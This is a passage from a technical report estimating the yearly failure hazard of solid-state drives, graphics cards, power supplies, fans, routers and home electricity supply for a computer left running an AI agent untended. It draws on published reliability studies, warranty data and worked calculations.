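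The Facebook data also show that the failure rate rose while the controllers of new drives were finding and retiring weak cells, then fell, and rose again towards the end of life. In one group of servers, the failure rate during wear-out was 82% higher than the early rate, according to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017). "Failure" here means at least one error that the drive could not correct, so many of these drives kept working. Hotter drives failed more often, but slowing them down when they got hot removed much of the effect.

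The largest study, *A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues, 2020), found the lowest failure rates. It covered almost 1.4 million drives in storage systems that NetApp had sold to businesses. Customers replaced 0.22% of the drives a year, though the rate ranged from 0.07% to almost 1.2% depending on the model. Maneas and colleagues put the rate in Google's data centres at 1 to 2.5%. Failures of the NetApp drives became more frequent for the first 12 to 15 months, then less frequent over the next 6 to 12. The peak rate was two to three times the rate later in the drives' lives.

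Wear from writes can hardly have caused many of the drive replacements at NetApp. Even models with two or three years in the field had used less than 2% of their rated write cycles on average, and only one drive in a thousand had used more than a third. Firmware had a much larger effect. In one family of drives, the replacement rate fell more than tenfold from one firmware version to the next, and in another, a later version had more than ten times the replacement rate of an earlier one. About 70% of the drives had the same version in every snapshot of the data. An untended drive will also keep its firmware, so the owner's last update may affect its lifespan more than anything the agent does.

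None of these studies followed many drives to the end of their rated endurance. They provide evidence that a lightly used drive rarely wears out within five or six years, but little evidence about a drive that an agent fills and erases every day.

### Sudden death, read-only mode and lost blocks

Solid-state drives often fail because of their electronics or firmware while most of the flash still works. In NetApp's records, a third of replacements followed a hardware error so severe that the system immediately stopped using the drive. Another third were preventive, and only 0.6% of the replaced drives had become completely unresponsive.

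When the boot drive fails suddenly, the agent may keep running for minutes or even hours, because the operating system holds recently used files in memory. The agent crashes when it needs data that isn't in memory. A watchdog can then restart the computer, but without a working boot drive the computer can't load the operating system, so the agent stays down permanently.

Some drives stop accepting writes before they fail completely. On the Seagate models that Klein describes, a "life left" reading starts at 100, the threshold for replacing the drive is 10, and at 0 the drive is read-only. *The Life and Death of SSDs and HDDs* (2020) reports that Google's logs have separate flags for dead drives and read-only ones. Read-only mode lets an owner copy the files, but it does little for an agent. The program might still load and send requests to a hosted model, but it couldn't save a record of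 what it had done, so after a restart it might answer the same message twice. More likely, its database would fail to open or the operating system would not finish starting. Read-only mode therefore counts here as a permanent stop.

A more common fault is losing a small piece of data. Schroeder and colleagues found that between 20 and 63% of Google's drives, depending on the model, had at least one read error in four years that retrying could not fix. Google replaced its solid-state drives less often than its hard disks, but the solid-state drives had more of these errors. A home machine usually has no other copy of the lost data. An error in a system file may make the next restart fail, while one in an old log does no harm. If one such error in twenty hits something the agent needs, which is a guess, the Google figures add 0.3 to 1.2% a year to the hazard. Sudden power cuts can also corrupt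 data on a healthy drive.

### Months without power

Charge slowly leaks out of flash cells, and it leaks faster from worn ones. According to Klein, a drive can be stored without power for at most one year when new, six months at half its rated life and one month at the end of it. Of the three manufacturers he looked at, only Crucial had documented these limits. The limits are probably cautious, and a drive is unlikely to lose all its data as soon as it passes them.

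Fading data has little effect on a running agent, because the drive's controller can correct and rewrite the data while it has power. It matters if the machine stays off for a long time after a power cut. An agent that writes 50 gigabytes a day uses 30% of the rated writes of a 600-terabyte drive in ten years. By Klein's figures, the drive should then keep its data for roughly eight months without power. After two years without power, the agent's files may be damaged even though every part of the computer still works. The same applies to a spare solid-state drive kept in storage.

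### The yearly hazard

For the first five years, the low estimate is 0.5%, close to Backblaze's rate for drives more than a year old. The central estimate is 1.5%, which is Backblaze's 0.84% plus 0.3% for lost blocks, rounded up because a home may be hotter than a data centre. The high estimate is 3%, a little above the top of Google's range. The central and high rates increase after year five to allow for wear-out that nobody has yet observed, and all the rates beyond ten years are guesses.

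| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year, age 0 to 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Hazard per year, age 5 to 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Hazard per year, over 10 (assumed) | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Still working after 5 years | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| Still working after 10 years | 95% | 84% | 67% |

A solid-state drive's chance of failing averages a little under 2% a year over its first decade, with a range of 0.5 to 4%. The average is about half that of a hard drive. This estimate assumes that the agent writes no more than about 100 gigabytes a day to a drive rated for 600 terabytes, which would use up 61% of the rating in ten years. For a machine that swaps a terabyte a day, dividing the drive's rated endurance by its daily writes is a better guide to its lifespan than any of these rates.

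## How long do graphics cards last under constant use?

A desktop that runs its own language model stops when its graphics card dies. No public data set appears to track consumer graphics cards for years, as Backblaze's does for drives. Shops publish warranty returns for consumer cards, but these cover only a year or two of mostly light use. Data centres publish failure records for cards under heavy load all day, but those are server models. Cryptocurrency miners ran consumer cards around the clock, which is the closest match, but a sound failure rate is hard to get from them.

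### Warranty returns

Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer, publishes the share of each brand's graphics cards that customers return under warranty. Tom's Hardware's *Swiss Retailer Stats Reveal Which GPU Brand Has the Highest Failure Rates* lists rates from 0.4% for Gainward to 2.5% for Sapphire, with most of the named brands between 1% and 2.5%. The retailer includes any brand with at least 300 sales in two years but doesn't say how many cards it sold. For a brand with only 300 sales, a rate of 1.4% would mean about four returned cards. The ranking also changes between snapshots. XFX had the worst rate, 2.5%, in the one that HotHardware's *GPU And Motherboard Failure Rates At Swiss PC Store* describes, but 2.0% in the Tom's Hardware list.

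These figures are hard to turn into annual rates. HotHardware takes them to be failures within two years of purchase, so 1.4% would be 0.7% a year. If the shop instead divides its warranty cases by all sales of the last two years, the average card is a year old and the annual rate is about 1.4%.

The German retailer Mindfactory released larger numbers in 2020. Thubron reports in *Retailer says Radeon 5000 series has double the failure rate* that customers returned 3,059 of the 120,380 cards sold, or 2.5%. Rates by model ranged from 0.95% for AMD's 5500 XT to 5.35% for NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti, and one PowerColor card reached 13.18%. None of these models had been on sale for two full years, so the annual return rate was probably higher than 2.5%.

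Some of the returned cards were not faulty. Tom's Hardware's *Retailer's Statistics Claim Higher RMA Rate for AMD 5000 Series GPUs* (2020) points out that Mindfactory gave no reasons for the returns and that one AMD series had early software trouble. A reader commented under the article that he had sent back two RTX 2080 Tis before realising he had wired them incorrectly. Other cards were probably dead on arrival, which hardly matters for an untended agent because the owner would find the fault during setup.

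Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, tests its machines before shipping them, so it can separate early defects from later failures. In 2014, it reported that 1.61% of its newest NVIDIA cards had failed in testing and 0.64% after delivery. The previous generation, which had been in use for longer, had reached 1.57% after delivery. The company's latest report, from January 2026, gives much lower failure rates of 0.25% for NVIDIA's own GeForce cards, 0.40% for Asus and 0.45% for PNY. But these are the three best brands at a company that avoids unreliable ones, and many of the cards were probably less than a year old. The company also mentioned one "glaring exception", the high-wattage version of a professional card, but did not give its failure rate.

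Puget Systems' records contain a little information about ageing. In a 2019 analysis, the company found that a GeForce card was the part most likely to fail in a machine less than a year old, but by the third year motherboards and power supplies were more likely to fail. None of NVIDIA's professional Quadro cards failed in customers' hands during the cards' first year, but failures rose sharply after that.

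Warranty data stop after two or three years, before most wear-out would appear. They also cover few hours of use. A card that runs games for two hours a day runs for 1,460 hours in two years, a total that a card under constant load reaches in 61 days. An agent's card falls somewhere between the two, since it is always on but often idle.

### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

Training a large language model takes thousands of cards, and one faulty card can halt the whole job, so operators log every stop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the stops for a model that Meta trained on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 data-centre cards. Over 54 days, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these stops to faulty cards and another 72 to the cards' main memory.

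The counts in the log do add up to 419, but one of the percentages is wrong. The 148 card faults are 35.3% of the total, and the table prints 30.1%. The same slip affects the paper's statement that card problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions, because the counts give 268 of 419, or 64%. The yearly rate comes from the counts:

16,384 × 54 / 365 = 2,424 card-years

(148 + 72) / 2,424 = 9.1% a year.

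Including all 268 card problems, such as overheating sensors and errors in the chip's own small memory, raises this to 11.1%.

A later run at Meta did better. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 cards. Card memory and faulty card processors caused 205 of the 678 interruptions they list. If each server held eight cards, which is usual, the rate is

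2.3 × 365 / 1,000 × (205 / 678) / 8 = 3.2% per card per year.

The 3.2% rate is about a third of the Llama 3 rate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to fixes for particular faults and the aggressive removal of malfunctioning cards. Someone running a single card at home can't weed out weak ones, so 3.2% may be optimistic for them.

Rates from other clusters vary widely. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), the team training the BLOOM model lost one or two of its 384 cards a week, or 14 to 27% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If IBM counted failures per eight-card server, that would be at most 3 to 7.5% per card per year. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) notes that even within one cluster of 16,000 older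 A100 cards, the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. A figure from 54 days of one job could easily be a few times too high or too low.

### From interruptions to dead cards

Many cards that interrupt a job still work. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, distinguishes faults that clear when the program restarts on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. For example, an uncorrectable memory error may crash one program but leave the card usable. The paper cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a smaller study of 256 cards.

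Applying these shares to the Llama 3 rate leaves between 2.5% and 7.0% a year. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because the shares cover failures of all kinds, and a restart is more likely to fix a software crash than a broken card. Meta needed significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, but more than three cards may have broken, because automatic systems can move a job to a spare server and leave the broken one for later repair.

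In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied errors on individual cards. They used 855 days of logs from Delta, an academic computer in Illinois with 848 A40 and A100 cards, for a total of about 1,986 card-years. The cards were busy 40 to 51% of the time on average, a lighter load than in a training run.

Serious memory faults affected very few of these cards. Six had double-bit errors, in which two bits flip together and the built-in correction can't repair them. Four ran out of spare memory to replace faulty rows, and four had errors that spread beyond one program. Even if these were 14 different cards and staff replaced all of them, the replacement rate would be 0.7% a year. Most of these errors appeared while the machine was still in testing. One card produced errors for 17 days in May 2022 because nobody was monitoring it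 closely enough to reset it, and an untended card at home could keep producing errors indefinitely.

Hangs were far more common. NVIDIA's recent cards, including its GeForce consumer cards, have a small helper processor, the GPU System Processor, that does some of the driver's work. On Delta, this processor stopped responding 2,136 times, or about 1.1 times per card-year, and more than 99% of these errors left the card unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the server. If a home card hung this often and nothing rebooted the machine, the median run would be 0.69 / 1.1 years, or under eight months.

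That is probably too pessimistic for an agent, because Delta's staff saw these errors mostly under demanding benchmarks. Firmware bugs can also cause them. An ordinary watchdog might not detect a hung card, because the operating system can keep running normally. The owner would need a script that regularly sends the model a test question and reboots the computer if no answer comes.

### The Titan supercomputer

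The best survival data come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 NVIDIA K20X cards. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 card-years of its records in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020).

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that for over two years, only one of Titan's 18,688 graphics cards failed each week, when Oak Ridge had expected one a day. That is 0.3% a year, which would imply a median life of about 250 years if the rate stayed constant. But failures began rising in July 2015. At the peak, three and a half years into service, the machine was losing 12 nodes a day (each node held one card), or 23% a year.

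The fault was in the circuit board, not the processor chip. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) traces it to failing resistors. Of the 19,319 cards in the older batch, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 by losing contact with the computer. The other 15,099 had no recorded failure, partly because Oak Ridge replaced many cards before they could fail. It had replaced 9,500 by July 2017. The 4,220 failures over 100,000 card-years average roughly 4% a year, but the cards never failed steadily at that rate.

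Heat made the fault worse, and NVIDIA's analysis for Oak Ridge identified it as the main contributor to the failures. Titan's cooling units were at the bottom of the cabinets, and cards near the top failed sooner and more often. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, also finds lower survival in the top third of the cabinets than in the bottom third. Neighbouring cards share the same heat and so tend to fail together (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*). A home card in a cramped, dusty case is probably more like a card at the top of a cabinet than one at the bottom.

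Since one bad component caused most of the failures, the 23% peak is a poor predictor of failure rates for other cards. The replacement cards may be a better guide. Zimmer and colleagues put their failure rate at about one card a day out of 9,500, or 3.8% a year, compared with 20% for the remaining old cards. Some of those failures may have been temporary errors. But Titan is a good reason to doubt any long lifetime extrapolated from two years with few failures, and the warranty data cover only about two years.

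### Cards from cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners kept consumer graphics cards under load day and night, sometimes for years, often at reduced power to save electricity. A record of how many of those cards failed, and at what age, would be better evidence of how long a home agent's card will last than any data from supercomputers.

Tests of second-hand mining cards can't replace such a record, because cards that failed in the mine never reached a buyer. Suppose a miner starts with 1,000 cards, loses 300 in three years and sells the rest. A reviewer who tests a few of the remaining 700 will find that nearly all work, although the hazard in the mine was 12% a year. These tests are evidence that constant load doesn't ruin every card, but they can't establish a failure rate.

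### How a card fails

Server cards such as the H100 and A100 usually have no fans, because the server blows air through them. Data-centre failure rates therefore leave out fans, which wear on most consumer cards. The 2020 Tom's Hardware article describes a broken fan bearing on its writer's own RTX 2070 Super, a model that had been on sale for little more than a year. A card with two or three fans can usually survive losing one, but it gets hotter and slows down, so the agent takes longer to answer. If every fan stops, the card may still run when idle but shut down during a long task.

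The thermal paste between the chip and its heat sink also dries out or squeezes out over the years. An owner can replace it in half an hour, but nobody does that on an untended machine. The first sign is again a slower card, and the extra heat shortens the life of the other parts.

Solder joints fail from repeated heating and cooling because the chip and the circuit board expand by different amounts, which strains the joints between them until one cracks. At first the crack may open only when the card is hot or only when it is cold, so the card works intermittently. Cui and colleagues list loose connections and contacts damaged by thermal cycles as common reasons for a card to "fall off the bus", meaning the computer can no longer reach it. Delta had 31 such errors, or 1.6 per 100 cards per year.

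Memory faults can be harder to notice. If a bit flips in the model's weights, reloading the file from the drive repairs it. A permanently bad memory cell damages the weights again at every load. A home agent with this fault may crash, or it may produce slightly worse text while still counting as running. In Meta's later run, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions, and staff traced them all to seven servers after investigations that took hours or days.

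High-power cards can also melt their power connectors. A card that draws 450 watts at 12 volts takes 37.5 amps, which the newer connector spreads over six pins at 6.25 amps each. If three pins make poor contact, the other three carry 12.5 amps each. Heat in a contact rises with the square of the current, so those pins produce four times as much heat. Limiting the card to 300 watts cuts the heat by more than half and usually slows an agent only slightly. On many systems the limit resets at every restart, so a start-up script has to reapply it.

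### Bursts of work or steady load

An agent's card works in bursts. It heats up while the model writes an answer and cools while the agent waits. Engineers often estimate solder fatigue with the Coffin–Manson relation, in which the number of cycles a joint survives falls as a power of the temperature swing:

N = C / (ΔT)ⁿ.

N is the number of cycles to failure, ΔT is the temperature swing in degrees, and C is a constant for the joint. For solder, n is around 2, so damage per year is proportional to the number of cycles per year times ΔT². The temperature swings in this table are assumptions.

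| Use of the card | Cycles per year | Swing | Fatigue compared with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming session a day, off overnight | 365 | 50°C | 1 |
| Constant full load, room warmer by day | 365 | 5°C | 0.01 |
| Agent with ten long tasks a day | 3,650 | 35°C | 4.9 |
| Agent with a short request every ten minutes | 52,560 | 10°C | 5.8 |

By this measure, bursts damage solder much more than steady load does. The last row probably overstates the damage, because a small temperature swing may only flex a joint without permanently deforming it. Short answers may also end before the whole board warms up.

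Steady load is worse than bursts for parts that age with heat or running time, such as the paste, the fan bearings and Titan's faulty resistors, and apparently also for the helper processor that hung on Delta. An agent's bursts are probably easier on a card overall than round-the-clock training, because heat was the main contributor to failures at Titan and the only problem these records link to thermal cycling is the rarer loss of contact. None of the studies compares the two directly. An owner can reduce damage from both heat and thermal cycling by capping the card's power, which lowers the peak temperature and makes each temperature swing smaller.

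### The yearly hazard

These estimates count only failures that a reboot can't fix, so they assume the machine reboots itself when the card hangs. For the first five years, the low estimate is 1% a year, which is in the middle of the Swiss warranty figures. It assumes an agent is no harder on a card than gaming is. The central estimate is 3%, slightly below the rates for Meta's later run and Titan's replacement cards, because some of those failures needed only a restart. It isn't lower still because a consumer card has fans that can break. The high estimate is 7%, which is the Llama 3 rate after removing the share of failures that a restart fixed at ByteDance.

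The rates for years five to ten are about double, because Titan's cards became so much less reliable with age.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year, age 0 to 5 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Hazard per year, age 5 to 10 | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Hazard per year, over 10 (assumed) | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| Still working after 5 years | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| Still working after 10 years | 86% | 64% | 33% |
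| Median life | 24 years | 12 years | 7 years |

The hazard averages about 4.5% a year over the first decade, with a range of 1.5 to 11%. That is close to the central estimate for a hard drive and more than twice the one for a solid-state drive, but the evidence for graphics cards is much weaker. Backblaze has tracked thousands of drives past the age of eight, while none of these sources has data on consumer cards beyond their third year. The central 3% could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. A card from a bad batch could have a failure rate above even the high estimate, and its owner would have no way of knowing this when leaving it to run.

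## How long do power supplies, fans and the remaining parts last?

A home computer can also stop because its power supply, motherboard, processor, memory or cooling fails, and a router failure cuts it off from the internet. Nobody seems to publish failure records for these parts that are as long as Backblaze's drive records. The evidence comes from manufacturers' ageing formulas, shops' warranty figures and two large studies of crashes and repairs, one of them from 2008.

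### How a power supply ages

A power supply converts mains electricity into the steady low voltages that chips need. It smooths the voltage with aluminium electrolytic capacitors, which are small cans that store charge. According to Chemi-Con's *Judicious Use of Aluminum Electrolytic Capacitors*, the liquid in each can slowly escapes through a rubber seal, so the capacitor stores less charge and its internal resistance rises. Cosel's *Reliability & Safety* lists a rougher voltage, an unstable output, and repeated start-up and shutdown as possible results in a power supply. A computer that keeps switching on and off may never finish loading its operating system.

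Heat speeds up the loss of liquid. Engineers usually assume that a capacitor's life doubles for every 10 °C of cooling:

L = L₀ × 2^((T₀ − T)/10).

L₀ is the rated life at the maximum temperature T₀, and L is the expected life when the air around the capacitor is at temperature T. A capacitor rated for 2,000 hours at 105 °C, in a hot power supply at 65 °C, should last

2,000 × 2⁴ = 32,000 hours, or 3.7 years.

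A better capacitor, rated for 5,000 hours at 105 °C and running at 55 °C, should last

5,000 × 2⁵ = 160,000 hours, or 18 years.

The second result is too optimistic. Chemi-Con says the doubling holds roughly between 60 and 95 °C and it has no test data for lower temperatures. It tells customers to treat any result above 15 years as 15, because the rubber seal also deteriorates. A TDK presentation hosted by the distributor DigiKey puts the typical life at ten years, but TDK sells a competing type of capacitor.

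The rule also leaves out the heat a capacitor generates as current flows in and out of it. If the manufacturer measured the rated life without this current, Chemi-Con's fuller formula for small capacitors halves the life for every 5 °C of self-heating. Five degrees would cut the 18 years to 9 and the 3.7 years to less than 2. But self-heating rises with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts self-heating by three-quarters. An agent that spends most of the day waiting therefore wears out its power supply fairly slowly.

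"Life" here means the time until the capacitor drifts outside its specification. A power supply with some margin can keep running for years after that, but a voltage surge can also destroy it in its first month.

### Warranties and returns

Corsair gives one of its power supply ranges a ten-year warranty, according to a Galaxus customer quoting its support team. A reviewer quoted on TechPowerUp distrusts anything beyond three to five years, because so many parts of a power supply can fail.

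A PC that runs four hours a day takes ten years to reach 14,600 hours of use, while an untended machine that runs continuously reaches that total in 20 months. GALAX, a maker of consumer PC hardware, states in its warranty that its products are not intended for uninterrupted use.

Measured return rates for power supplies are low. Galaxus' product page *Chieftec 2.3, PS II Active PFC* lists defect rates of 1.1 to 1.4% within 24 months for five brands, or about 0.6% a year. Tom's Hardware's *Retailer Shares Failure Rates for GPUs, Motherboards, SSDs, More* reports that 16 of 1,298 power supplies from a small Philippine shop failed over four years. If sales were steady, the average unit was two years old, which also gives about 0.6% a year. Puget Systems reports that 0.24% of the power supplies from its main brand failed in customers' hands.

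These figures mostly cover the first two years, when even a low-quality capacitor should still work, so they give only a lower bound on the hazard rate.

### Fans, dust and hot rooms

The fan manufacturer Sanyo Denki defines a fan's rated life as the time by which 10% of a batch has failed, counting a fan as failed when its speed drops below 70% of the original. The grease in the bearings usually limits a fan's life. One of the company's models has a rated life of 40,000 hours at 60 °C and 70,000 hours at 40 °C, or 4.6 and 8 years of constant running. Cooling by 20 °C therefore adds 75% to the fan's life, whereas it would quadruple a capacitor's.

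A rated life is one point on a survival curve. ebm-papst, another fan manufacturer, warns that it cannot be converted into a mean time between failures. If fans follow the Weibull model with an assumed α of 3 and 10% fail by year eight, about 1% fail by year four and half by year fifteen. Real conditions can be harsher. Sanyo Denki describes fans with a rated life of 50,000 hours that broke down after three years, or 26,000 hours, but the account promotes a longer-lasting fan, so the case is hardly typical.

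A computer can keep running after a fan stops. The processor slows down when it gets too hot, and it shuts the computer off only if slowing down isn't enough. An agent that just sends requests to a hosted model may need so little processing that the heat sink can cool the processor without a fan. A desktop running its own model is more likely to shut down during a long task, and then it usually stays off until someone presses the power button. If the fan in the power supply stops and the temperature inside rises by 20 °C, the 18-year capacitor lasts only 4.6 years.

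An unventilated room adds to all of this. In a closed cupboard, the temperature rises until heat escapes through the walls as fast as the computer produces it:

temperature rise = power / (wall area × heat loss per square metre per degree).

Suppose the cupboard has 10 square metres of wall and door, and each square metre loses 2 watts per degree of difference between the air inside and outside. A desktop that draws 300 watts for hours would warm the cupboard by 15 °C, one that averages 80 watts by 4 °C, and a 5-watt computer by a quarter of a degree. On a 30 °C day, the busy desktop would sit in 45 °C air. Arctic's *P12 Pro PST CO*, a fan sold for continuous operation, is rated for at most 40 °C, according to its data sheet.

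Summer heat shortens the capacitors' life only modestly. If the room is 10 °C warmer for three months a year, they age 15 months' worth in every 12 months, and their 18-year life falls to about 15 years. The greater danger is that the machine overheats and shuts off on a single hot afternoon.

Dust collects on fan blades and between the fins of heat sinks, so an uncleaned computer gradually gets hotter. No study cited here measures how fast. If dust warmed the capacitors by one extra degree each year, the 18-year capacitor would last about 12 years. Dust can also cause electrical faults. Nightingale and colleagues give the example of a conductive speck that partly bridges two tracks on a circuit board.

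### Crashes on a million PCs

Nightingale and colleagues searched crash reports from about 950,000 consumer PCs for three kinds of crash that they could confidently attribute to hardware. In the first, the processor or its supporting chips detect an internal error. In the second, one bit has flipped in the memory that holds the operating system's code. The researchers could check for this because they knew what the code should be. In the third, the disk fails to return data the system needs. The table covers the 124,591 PCs that ran for at least 30 days in total during the eight months.

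| Source of the crash | Chance of a first crash | Chance of a second, after one | Chance of a third, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and supporting chips | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2 |
| Disk | 1 in 270 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 1.7 |

The memory figure is probably far too low, since the operating system's code filled only about 1.5% of an average PC's memory. A flipped bit elsewhere may crash one program or corrupt a file without bringing down the computer.

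After one processor crash, another was about 65 times as likely, and 84% of repeat processor crashes occurred within ten days of running time. Across all three kinds of crash, the mean running time before a crash was 6.6 years, but it fell to 13.5 days after a first crash. A few PCs crashed repeatedly while most never crashed, so an average rate describes any one machine poorly.

PCs that crashed because of one part were also more likely to crash because of another. Thirteen PCs had both processor and disk crashes, but only about three would be expected to if the two were independent. Five had both processor and memory crashes, against an expected 0.5. Nightingale and colleagues suspect shared causes, such as a flaw in the connection between the parts.

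Laptops were 25 to 60% less likely to crash than desktops, which is encouraging for anyone hosting an agent on an old laptop. PCs with processors running slightly below their rated speed also crashed less often. The paper reports a reduction of 39 to 80%, but its own odds give 28 to 44%. The larger figures are how much more often the PCs at rated speed crashed. An owner can cap the processor's speed before leaving the machine and lose little, since a text agent rarely needs full speed.

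### When a crash becomes a permanent stop

Nightingale and colleagues distinguish faults by how long they last. A transient fault, such as a stray particle flipping a bit, causes one crash and disappears after a restart. A permanent fault, such as a burnt-out chip, prevents the restart. An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that only sometimes causes a crash. They estimate that intermittent faults were present in 39% of the PCs that had a processor crash and 19% of those that had a memory crash.

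An intermittent fault can end an untended run even if the computer is set to restart after each crash, because a restart can fail. A computer that crashes every 13.5 days restarts 27 times a year. If each restart has a 95% chance of succeeding (an assumed figure), the chance that all 27 succeed is 0.95²⁷, or 25%.

The study also allows a rough estimate of how often such faults appear. A mean of 6.6 years to a crash is about 15% a year for a PC that is always on. Processors account for 55% of the PCs that crashed, so

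15% × 0.55 × 0.39 = 3.2% a year

would develop an intermittent processor fault. This may be too high for a modern computer, because the PCs date from 2008 or earlier and their owners switched many of them on and off every day. On the other hand, the crash reports leave out permanent faults. Processor crashes were more common on newer PCs than on older ones, so there is at least no sign that processors wear out within a few years.

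### Which parts need repair

Data-centre repair records include permanent faults. *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2017) analysed about 290,000 repair tickets from hundreds of thousands of servers.

| Part | Share of tickets |
|---|---|
| Hard drive | 81.84% |
| Memory | 3.06% |
| Power | 1.74% |
| Motherboard | 0.57% |
| Solid-state drive | 0.31% |
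| Fan | 0.19% |
| Processor | 0.04% |

Staff had entered most of the remaining tickets by hand or left them uncategorised. Processors rank last among the parts in these tickets, although they rank first among the causes of crashes on home PCs. One likely reason is that Nightingale and colleagues counted errors in the supporting chips and connections as processor crashes, while repair tickets are filed under the faulty part.

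Hard drives dominate partly because a server often holds many of them, and about half of the drive tickets were warnings rather than breakdowns. The shares aren't failure rates, but they allow a rough check. If each server had ten drives and 4% of drives a year produced a ticket, memory, power, motherboard, fans and processor would together produce

10 × 4% × (5.60 / 81.84) = 2.7 tickets per 100 servers a year.

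Many of those faults would not have stopped the server. The median response time to fan, memory and hard drive faults was between 7 and 18 days, because backup hardware and software kept the service running.

Shops report more trouble with motherboards than the tickets suggest. HotHardware lists warranty rates at Digitec Galaxus from 2.8% for MSI to 4.9% for Supermicro, or 1.4 to 2.5% a year if those rates cover two years. At the Philippine shop, 17 of 858 boards failed, about 1% a year. Puget Systems reports an average failure rate of 5 to 6%, but it catches more than three-quarters of the faulty boards before delivery, so fewer than 1.5% fail after customers receive them. It also rejects boards for minor faults such as a dead USB port, which wouldn't stop an agent from running.

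Memory rarely fails outright. Puget Systems reports failure rates of 0.19% for Kingston and 0.27% for Micron. It reports a rate of about 2.5% for current desktop processors from both AMD and Intel, but that figure includes chips that failed in the factory.

### The router and modem

An agent that calls a hosted model needs a working router and, in many homes, a separate modem. Galaxus' *Netgear Nighthawk RS100*, a product page from June 2026, gives defect rates within 24 months of 1.3 to 2.3% for brands ranked 19th to 23rd. An April version, Digitec's *Netgear Nighthawk RS100*, gives rates of up to 3% at the bottom of the list. These rates average about 0.7 to 1.5% a year, and better-ranked brands have lower rates.

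These rates are more relevant than the ones for PC parts because most people leave their router on all the time. Two years of warranty data therefore cover about 17,500 hours of use. The data don't extend past two years, although FRITZ! offers a five-year warranty on one home router.

Routers also freeze, and in an empty house the agent then stays offline until a power cut restarts the router. A timer plug that switches the router off for a minute every night removes most of this risk but adds another device that can fail. Warranty figures probably don't include most freezes, since few people return a router that works again after a restart.

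### The yearly hazard

The power supply's central rate for the first five years is 1%, somewhat above the return rates because the machine never switches off. The motherboard, processor and memory together have a central rate of 2%, near the middle of the Swiss motherboard figures. Their high rate of 4% is the estimate for intermittent processor faults plus an allowance for permanent ones.

Each cell shows the hazard per year up to age five, then the hazard per year from five to ten. The central estimate for fans uses the Weibull curve above, which averages 0.5% a year over the first five years and 3.6% over the next five. It assumes that two fans matter and half of their failures stop the machine. The router's central rate is 1%, and the high rate of 2% allows for a separate modem. All the rates for years five to ten rely heavily on judgement.

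| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 0.5%, 1% | 1%, 3% | 2.5%, 8% |
| Motherboard, processor, memory | 1%, 1% | 2%, 3% | 4%, 6% |
| Fans | 0.2%, 1% | 0.5%, 3.5% | 2%, 8% |
| Router and modem | 0.5%, 1% | 1%, 2% | 2%, 4% |
| All of these parts | 2.2%, 4% | 4.5%, 11.5% | 10.5%, 26% |
| All still working after 5 years | 90% | 80% | 59% |
| All still working after 10 years | 73% | 45% | 16% |

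The combined hazard averages about 8% a year over the first decade, with a range of 3 to 18%. That is higher than the central estimate for either a drive or a graphics card, mainly because it covers so many parts. For a small computer without fans, the central estimate is 4% a year for the first five years and 8% a year after that, which leaves 55% working after ten years. A desktop with a cheap power supply in a hot cupboard could exceed the high estimate, since its capacitors might pass their rated life before year four.

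## How often does a home lose electricity, and for how long?

In most places, power cuts are far more common than hardware failures. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), the average US electricity customer had 1.5 interruptions in 2024 and spent 11 hours without power. The central estimate of the combined failure rate for the power supply, motherboard, fans and router is about 8% a year, so power cuts happen roughly nineteen times as often as failures of those parts.

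For a machine without a battery, the number of power cuts matters much more than their length, because a two-minute cut switches it off just as a two-day cut does. After each cut, the machine has to restart by itself.

### What SAIDI and SAIFI count

Utilities calculate both measures from a list of the year's cuts. SAIDI is the average time without power per customer, and SAIFI is the average number of interruptions:

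SAIDI = sum of (customers affected × duration) / all customers

SAIFI = sum of customers affected / all customers.

Suppose a village has 100 homes. One cut hits 50 of them for two hours, another hits 20 different homes for five hours, and the remaining 30 never lose power. SAIDI is (100 + 100) / 100, or 2 hours, and SAIFI is 70 / 100, or 0.7. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average time without power per affected home, about 2.9 hours.

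Neither measure includes very short cuts, and the threshold varies. The usual American standard ignores cuts of five minutes or less, although some utilities use another limit, according to Catalyst Cooperative's guide to the US data, *core_eia861__yearly_reliability*. Florida counts cuts of one minute or longer. Germany starts at three minutes, according to BDEW's *Versorgungszuverlässigkeit Strom in Deutschland* (2025).

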